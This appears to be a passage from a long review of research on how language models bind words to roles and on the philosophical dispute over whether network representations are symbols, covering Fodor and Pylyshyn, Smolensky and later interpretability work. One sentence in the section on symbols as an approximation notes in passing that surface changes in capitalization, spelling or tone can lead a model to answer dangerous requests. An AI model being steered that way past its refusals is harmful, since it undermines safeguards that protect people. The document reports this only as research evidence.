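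The baseline is the accuracy expected if the equation had learned nothing about the new pairs. All the familiar words could still be placed, and the remaining n words would be assigned at random to the remaining n positions, which succeeds with a probability of 1/n!. With two new pairs, that is 50 percent. On the examples used to tune the method, accuracy with two new pairs was 94 percent for logic, rounded to 100 percent for code and the three language tasks, and was only 43 percent for arithmetic. The final tests showed the same pattern, with accuracy clearly above the baseline on every task except arithmetic. The evidence that GPT-OSS uses reusable parts is therefore weak for arithmetic, even though the equation reproduced the model's answers well when it was fitted to examples that included all the pairs.

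Success also depended on a penalty that encourages the equation to use fewer dimensions. For the full stops after sentences, the penalty raised accuracy with five new pairs from zero to between 86 and 90 percent in three language models. This does not undermine the result, because a penalty cannot create regularities that the activations lack. In a control, the method failed on a network in which the researchers had assigned each pair an arbitrary vector.

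The pairs were new to the equation, but they may have appeared many times in the language models' training data. The result is therefore compatible with earlier findings that networks often fail on combinations absent from their training data, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the data contained it only as a subject. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop consistent representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

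### Tags that connect names to attributes

Language models can also use a simpler kind of binding when each item has its own activation. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They found that the model adds matching tags to the activations of each name and its country, one pair for Alice and France and another for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

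Addition is enough here because the tags stay at separate words. If the model added all four activations together, the total would be the same whether Alice lived in France or in Thailand.

To test the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first and second tag, then used it to swap them. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text:

| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
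|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors | 97% | 100% |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently named the other person's city, whereas confusion would have produced scores of about 50 percent. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs. This is good evidence that the model uses the tags to pair people with countries, and that the tags are separable from the names and countries, which stayed the same when the tags changed.

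The tags were also partly independent of the task. In texts about three people, tags from a task about favourite foods gave 80 percent accuracy on the capitals task, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. The capitals task's own tags gave 88 percent, and chance was 33 percent. But the tags are not discrete, since mixtures of two tags often worked as new tags, and the model confused two tags only when they were close together. Models also do not use tags for every task. In a multiple-choice task, a related model stored the answer's letter directly in the activation of the option it labelled.

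Later work suggests that the tags partly record order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) identified a subspace that encodes whether an item came first, second and so on in the text, and showed that it affects which attribute the model retrieves. Feng and Steinhardt had found that changing the apparent position of an activation made little difference. The two results are compatible if the model uses order to create a tag and then carries the tag along with the word.

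Language models retrieve items by position less reliably when there are many items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked for items near the beginning or end of a text but was unreliable in the middle, where the models depended more on two other mechanisms. These positional tags therefore differ from a programmer's variable, which works equally well wherever it appears in a list.

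### Variables in abstract patterns

A model might draw on what it already associates with names and countries. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using patterns of arbitrary words. In an ABA pattern such as "cup lamp cup", the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After two examples of a pattern, Llama3-70B completed a third with 95 percent accuracy.

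Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and heads in later layers look up the word that plays this role in the unfinished example. To separate the role from the word, they built pairs of prompts where the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the activations of the early or middle heads between the prompts shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Disabling the heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all were disabled.

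These A's and B's are close to a logician's variables, but they are not completely abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns to find out when such variables develop. They subtracted the average activation for one role, added the average for the other, and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. The network almost never switched after training on 200 different examples, but always switched after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it switched in 5 percent of cases after training on two patterns and in 95 percent after training on ten.

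In another experiment, some networks were trained on data where each word appeared in only one role, so they could succeed by memorizing which words were A's. These networks were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but swapping the roles had almost no effect on them. Correct answers alone are therefore poor evidence of role structure. The variety of the data mattered much more than the design of the network, and even simple networks without attention developed roles that could be swapped.

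### A running count with blurred values

A variable can also hold a number. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained recurrent networks to receive between 1 and 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. These networks process one item at a time and carry a single activation forward, and they were never given a label for any number.

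The researchers searched for a rotation of the activation that would isolate the count in one block of numbers. They then copied that block from one run into another. If a network that has processed three items receives a count of five, it should respond five times. In the main version of the task, this worked well enough to show that the networks count up while processing the items and count down while responding. Individual units did not reliably show where the count was stored. In one network, two units closely tracked the count, but copying both had the right effect only 39.9 percent of the time.

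The count was not fully discrete. Copying it worked less well as the numbers got larger or further apart, and the decline was fairly smooth. In a computer program, replacing 3 with 17 is as reliable as replacing 3 with 4. Part of the decline may come from the method, because small numbers were more common in the examples used to train the networks and to find the rotation.

A minor change to the task also made the structure harder to identify. When the items and the responses used the same token, no rotation separated the count cleanly. A more flexible linear mapping did, with over 95 percent accuracy, but it worked about equally well for a program with one count and for a program with two. DISCOVER's matrix W is similarly flexible, so a good fit may not show which structure a network uses. Small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, solved the task by recounting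 the items at each step instead of keeping a running count.

### Binding people and opinions

All these experiments use tasks whose structure the researchers knew in advance. DISCOVER needs a list of possible roles, and the other methods need prompts in which only one role changes at a time. Ordinary text has metaphors, incomplete sentences and roles that nobody has listed.

None of these studies tested whether a network binds a voice, a well-known person or a political position to a role. Feng and Steinhardt came closest with a task that paired first names with short biographies and asked for each person's occupation. Replacing the activation of a name had the expected effect, but replacing part of a biography did not, because the information was spread over many words. Tags from this task also transferred poorly to the capitals task, where accuracy was 47 percent.

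Steering with the political directions in earlier sections can make a text more conservative, but it also does not show whether the model tracks which person holds the conservative view when two people disagree. An edit like the one for "clever" could test this. Given "The liberal senator interviewed the conservative journalist", researchers could swap the roles of the two adjectives and ask who is more likely to support a tax cut. If the answer changed from the journalist to the senator while the rest of the sentence stayed intact, the model would be binding a political position to a person.

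## The dispute over whether these representations are symbols

Philosophers and psychologists disagreed about how a network could distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" long before anyone could edit a language model's activations. Experiments have since settled some of the disagreement about what networks can do, but experiments alone cannot settle the remaining question of what makes something a symbol.

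### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in 1988, is an attack on connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. It starts from a fact about language. Someone who had memorized an English phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, yet have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and argue that thought has it too:

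1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Thought is like this in general, which needs an explanation.
3. To think something is to be in a state that represents it. Connectionists agree with this.
4. If the states for the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, the two abilities naturally go together. If each state is a single item without parts, there is no reason why they should.
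5. Mental representations therefore have parts and structure, as sentences do. They form a language of thought.
6. Connectionist networks activate representations and link them, but do not build them out of parts. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level where it represents things, although a network could implement a language of thought, much as circuits implement a computer program.

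The argument doesn't assume that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, which makes it harder to reject than older arguments that do. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect it to apply to animals. They would bet that few animals can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

They also considered a network with separate features for "John as the lover" and "John as the loved". If these features have no parts, they are no more related to each other than to a feature for "has a handle", so a network could easily have one without the other. McCoy and colleagues found evidence against this arrangement in GPT-OSS, except in arithmetic, so the objection is much weaker against that model.

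Other researchers doubt that people are as systematic as the argument assumes. *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* points to studies of language and behaviour that question this assumption. Griffiths and colleagues note that both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. These findings show that human reasoning is not perfectly systematic, but they don't affect the basic case in the first step, since nobody seems to understand "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".

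The networks of 1988 could do little with sentences, but current ones can produce many new sentences. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and say that such a network implements symbols.

### Could be systematic or must be systematic

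In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin turned that response into a dilemma. They argued that a network that cannot explain systematicity is a poor theory of the mind, while one that explains it with processes that depend on the parts of its representations is only an implementation of a language of thought. McLaughlin posed the same dilemma again in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

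Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had often tried to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. They illustrate the argument with a network in which each unit stands for one concept, and say it also holds when a concept is a pattern over many units. If that were right, no network could represent structure. But everyone agrees that networks can implement a symbol-processing computer, which can represent structure. The argument must therefore fail for some patterns over many units, and Chalmers thinks it probably fails for others that do not implement symbols.

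Chalmers supported this with an experiment. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into the activations of 13 units. A second network learned to turn the compressed active sentence into the compressed passive one. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and a network trained in the opposite direction did equally well. The second network never extracted the individual words, which an ordinary symbol-processing program would have to do. However, the first network had trained on all the sentences, and they all followed the same pattern, so the test sentences were new only in a very limited way.

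Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated such demonstrations. They accept that someone can wire a network to represent "a loves b" whenever it can represent "b loves a". But someone could equally well wire it to link "a loves b" with some unrelated thought, or with *The Last of the Mohicans*. A theory of the mind has to explain why thought must be systematic, so it isn't enough to show that a network can be systematic.

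Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, systematicity only has to develop reliably under the conditions in which minds grow up. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, adds that the term "connectionist architecture" is too vague, because a network built to combine every item with every role by tensor products must be systematic, even if networks in general are not.

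In Li and Webb's training experiments, the same kind of network learned interchangeable roles from varied data but only memorized words when each word had a single role. This supports Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a network's design alone does not guarantee such structure. It is also a first step toward the account Chalmers asked for of the conditions that produce it. Griffiths and colleagues describe another such condition, meta-learning, in which a network practises on a long series of small learning problems and so gets better at generalizing from a few examples. They report that ordinary training on perfectly systematic data does not reliably have this effect.

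Symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could have one list of nouns for subjects and another for objects, with "John" only on the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because English puts subject and object noun phrases in the same category, and they cite evidence that children never treat them differently. Their theory must therefore also explain why minds develop a grammar with one shared category instead of two separate lists.

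### Whether the parts of a tensor product are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin also object to tensor products, which Smolensky proposed in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* as a method for binding items to roles. They count one representation as a genuine part of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Guarini illustrates this with "Jack loves Jill", which nobody can write without writing "Jack". In the invented example from the previous section, the vector for "cats" was (2, 1), but it appears nowhere in the grid for "cats chase dogs", whose rows were (2, 2) and (4, −2). A calculation can recover the vector, but Fodor and McLaughlin hold that something absent from the representation cannot cause anything.

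They also object that a vector has no unique set of parts. The same grid is also the sum of two others, one with the rows (2, 2) and (0, 0) and one with the rows (0, 0) and (4, −2), and neither corresponds to "cats" or "dogs" in a role. Guarini replies that one could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and that "Jack" is a part because the system that reads the sentence divides it at the spaces. Likewise, a network's connections can determine which way of dividing a vector matters.

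The edits by McCoy and colleagues can test this reply. Moving "clever" to another role usually changed GPT-OSS's answers as intended. In sentences with prepositional phrases, a vector for the wrong grammatical change hardly ever worked, so dividing the representation into words and roles made a difference that other divisions did not. If a cause is something that predictably changes the effect when altered, the combination of "clever" and its role is a cause of the model's answer.

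The same item and role vectors predict the effect of an edit in many different sentences. A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could correctly say that the edit replaces one whole activation with another, and that later layers respond to the whole, but this doesn't explain that consistency. The edits therefore answer much of the causal objection. But they cannot show that tensor products have parts by Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, because no experiment can make (2, 1) appear in the grid.

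The objection also applies less well to current language models than to Smolensky's original proposal. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own activation, so some parts do have their own places. Griffiths and colleagues compare the way Transformers use information at one position to find information at another to a computer looking up addresses in memory.

In the 1997 paper *Language of Thought*, Aydede rejects the definition, arguing that whether a representation's parts appear separately is a detail of implementation. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn had required only that complex representations have a structure that determines their meaning and that the processes acting on them be sensitive to this structure. For Aydede, networks that meet both conditions without separate parts would be new and exciting examples of a language of thought, not alternatives to one.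 Guarini disagrees about the same networks, arguing that if the parts never appear, the network's processing steps differ from those of a symbol system, so the network doesn't implement one.

Monner and Reggia (2013), in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, side with Aydede in practice. They trained a network to match sentences such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block" with scenes, and it handled new sentences and scenes. They call its symbols latent, meaning that training, not the designers, created them as patterns across the network's layers. They suspect that a rival network also has latent symbols, although its designers presented it as systematic without symbols.

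If any internal structure that produces systematic behaviour counts as a symbol system, then "systematic thought requires symbols" is true by definition, and no network could be a counterexample. The claim is informative only if symbols have other features that researchers can look for separately. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that Smolensky's solution failed.

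### Six marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) give such a list in *The best game in town*, which defends the language of thought using research on perception, infants, animals and automatic reasoning.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A representation has separate parts | One can replace "red" in "red square" and leave "square" unchanged |
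| Role-filler independence | An item stays the same in different roles | "John" is the same item as lover and as loved |
| Predicate-argument structure | The representation applies a property or relation to something | "Tall" applies to John |
| Logical operators | There are items for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | "Not a square" contains an item for "not" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Many kinds of reasoning can use the representation | A belief about John helps with both planning and explaining |
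| Abstract conceptual content | The content goes beyond how something looks or sounds | "Square" covers the sight, the feel and the word |

They treat these six marks as a cluster that tends to occur together, so a representation can belong to a language of thought without having all of them. This makes the theory more flexible than Fodor and McLaughlin's definition but harder to refute, because there is no fixed number of missing marks that would count against it.

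The list is more demanding than the five tests used for the cases here. Role-filler independence is close to binding, and abstract content is a demanding form of invariance, but none of the five tests checks for logical operators. GPT-OSS can choose a valid conclusion, but that doesn't show it has a reusable representation of "not". A direct test would edit the activations to move "not" from one premise to another, then check whether the model draws the conclusion that follows from the altered premises.

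The liberal-conservative direction has some marks of a symbol and lacks others. It affects both the essays the model writes and its judgments of other people's statements, which is a modest form of inferential promiscuity. But it is a scale rather than a discrete part, and nobody has shown that the model applies it to one person in a sentence and not to another.

### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, takes a position between eliminating symbols from theories of thought and treating neural networks as implementations of symbol systems. On this view, the exact laws of thought are numerical laws about large numbers of units. Symbols and rules describe the overall pattern approximately, as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Smolensky expects symbolic descriptions to work well when people consciously follow a rule and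 only roughly when they act on intuition. A theory should explain where the approximation holds and why.

Smolensky's example is how children learn past tenses. Many first say "went", then "goed", and later "went" again. This is puzzling if a child has stored the fact that the past of "go" is "went", because learning other verbs should not affect that fact. In a network, all the verbs share the same connections. The connections that produce "went" are strong enough when the network has learned only a few verbs, most of them irregular. Once it learns many regular verbs, which push the output towards "-ed", those connections are too weak until further practice strengthens them. Supporters of symbols say instead that a newly learned rule for "-ed" temporarily overrides the stored exception.

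Smolensky also expects the units of a network to stand for features finer than everyday concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that symbolic theories have long used such features too, in phonetics, vision and the study of word meaning. Linguists described "b" as a voiced sound made with both lips well before anyone found a voicing direction in WavLM, so finding such directions doesn't favour either side.

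Approximation and implementation make different predictions about errors. Under Guarini's strict definition, a system implements a higher-level description only if that description gives a complete and precise account of how the system behaves, as a BASIC program does for the computer that runs it. By that standard, GPT-OSS has not been shown to implement the structure McCoy and colleagues describe, because about one edit in ten failed. Some failures may be due to the fitted equation rather than the model, so the failure rate alone cannot establish whether GPT-OSS implements the structure or only approximates it.

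Some of the errors neural networks make fit Smolensky's view better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because they depend on details that a symbolic description leaves out. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute people's errors with complicated sentences to limits of memory and attention, which leave the underlying rules intact. Such limits should make long or complex inputs harder. They would not explain why changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request, as Griffiths and colleagues report. Nor would they explain why the number variables in Grant and colleagues' networks became less reliable as the numbers moved further apart.

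Chalmers doubts that the word "implementation" matters much. Conditioning is real, but that does not let a behaviourist dismiss every other theory of the mind as an implementation of conditioning. Similarly, even if networks turn out to implement symbols when they combine concepts, symbols would not be a complete theory of perception, memory or judgments of similarity. A single network could therefore represent the words in a sentence with symbol-like roles and the age of a face on a smooth scale.

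### Three levels of explanation and two papers

Griffiths and colleagues approach the dispute through the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, to explain how someone adds 17 and 25, one can define a sum, describe how the person adds the units and carries the one, or describe what the neurons do. Someone who counts up from 17 solves the same problem with a different algorithm.

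A system can give all the answers that logic requires without applying logical rules internally. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols belong mainly at the computational level, where logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks learn to solve. Networks provide an increasingly complete account of the algorithmic level, which is how people solve those problems. For decades, researchers inferred that the mind contains symbols because people can combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Networks now do similar things, so these abilities no longer show that there are symbols at the algorithmic level.

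McCoy wrote this argument with four others and is also first author on *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which reports symbolic structure in the activations of seven language models. On a careful reading, the two papers are compatible. The 2025 paper says that behaviour is no longer enough to establish symbols at the algorithmic level, and that supporters need new kinds of evidence or a deeper understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems. It allows that networks might implement such systems, and says the truth probably lies between full implementation and no symbols at all. The 2026 paper supplies evidence from inside the networks.

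The 2025 argument relies heavily on treating networks as "subsymbolic" systems that behave as if they had symbols. This is in tension with McCoy and colleagues' claim that networks not designed for symbolic structure learn to use it. If that claim is right, these networks are poor examples of intelligence without symbols, and the networks' success would fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction that a systematic network must implement a symbol system.

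The 2026 experiments provide good evidence of structured representations, and the edits show that this structure affects later processing. But the experiments do not reveal the steps of that processing. An algorithm consists of representations and steps, so GPT-OSS could have symbol-like representations and still process them in a way that no set of symbolic rules describes exactly.

Neither paper settles what happens in people. Language models train on trillions of words of text, code and mathematics, which already have symbolic structure. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a human learner gets 10 to 100 million words, and report that models trained on that few are much less impressive. People could develop the same structure in another way, or develop a different structure.

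### Information, representation and error

Both sides so far have assumed that the activations represent something, but on a deflationary view, many of the directions that researchers find only carry information. A botanist can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use the rings as a record. Similarly, a probe might read a speaker's identity from HuBERT even if HuBERT doesn't use that information. Harding excludes such cases by requiring that the system use the information, which researchers can test with steering or deletion experiments.

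Use may not be enough, because many philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. A belief meets this requirement because what it is about can differ from what caused it, whereas tree rings do not, since only the botanist who reads them can be wrong about the tree's age. The Sydney Opera House neuron responded when the patient mistook a temple for the opera house, so it makes sense to say that the neuron misrepresented the temple.

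It is often unclear what would count as an error in an artificial network. CLIP's Trump neuron responds moderately to pictures of Mike Pence. That response is a mild error if the neuron stands for Trump alone, but correct if it stands for Trump and his associates. Any error can be removed by widening the neuron's meaning to include whatever activates it, but then no response could be an error, and the neuron would only carry information.

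One way to determine what a representation means is to look at what the network was trained to do. CLIP's training penalized it for matching a picture of Pence with a caption about Trump, so that match counts as an error in its final output. It isn't necessarily an error for Pence to activate the Trump neuron somewhat, because CLIP may represent Pence by a combination of neurons that includes this one. The β-VAE's training similarly sets a standard for the redrawn face as a whole, but not for the unit that researchers call "age".

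A researcher's label cannot determine what a representation means either. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that in the connectionist models of their time, the label on a node was taken to state what the node represents. In trained networks, researchers add the label afterwards, using a probe. Suppose that a language model places Bernie Sanders further to the left than his voting score does. A researcher using a probe trained on those scores would count this as the model's error. But if the direction the probe found represents a politician's reputation, the mistake may be in the label instead.

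Interventions can help distinguish between possible meanings of a direction, but only those the researcher has thought of. For example, if a direction stands for reputation, telling the model that a politician has become widely known as a moderate should shift the politician's position along it, even if their votes stay the same.

### What makes a direction stand for a person or a party

Smolensky observes that in traditional theories, symbols refer to things in the world and processes manipulate them according to their form. Systematicity, binding and successful edits all concern manipulation, so they don't establish whether a neuron for Barack Obama refers to the man or only tracks the words that tend to appear with his name.

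Part of this question can be tested. If the neuron tracked only the spelling, it should respond equally to anyone called Barack Obama, and it should not respond to "the 44th president of the United States". If it tracked the person, it should respond to that description, and less to other people with the same name. Its response to misspellings already suggests that it does more than match one string of letters. A similar test for a party could use a story in which the Republicans campaign for higher taxes and the Democrats campaign against them. A direction for Republican talking points should respond to the Democrats' arguments in this story, while a direction for the party should still respond to the Republican name.

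Even a perfect result would show only that the model has a concept of a particular person that does not depend on any one phrase. CLIP's neurons for Spider-Man and Trump have no obvious difference in kind, though only Trump is a real person. Reference must therefore depend partly on something outside the network.

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that a name refers to a person because of a chain of uses that goes back to that person, even if the speaker has never met them and believes false things about them. Most people who can refer to Aristotle, for example, have only read or heard about him. Such chains also connect Obama to a language model's training text, since people who had seen and heard him wrote about him and others repeated what they wrote. If such a chain is enough for reference, the model's words, and perhaps the neuron that helps produce them, can refer to Obama even if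 the model has never seen him.

Critics can reply that a chain requires each user to intend to refer to the same person as before, and that it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. A parrot that repeats "Obama" is also at the end of the same chain. Unlike the parrot, the model can, for example, answer questions about Obama and distinguish him from Trump, but those abilities again concern how it uses information.

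The problem is smaller for speech sounds, because a speech model receives the sounds themselves. But its input does not include the community of speakers for whom the "t" sounds in "tap" and "stop" are the same phoneme. So whether a code in HuBERT stands for a phoneme or a type of noise also depends partly on how people use the sounds.
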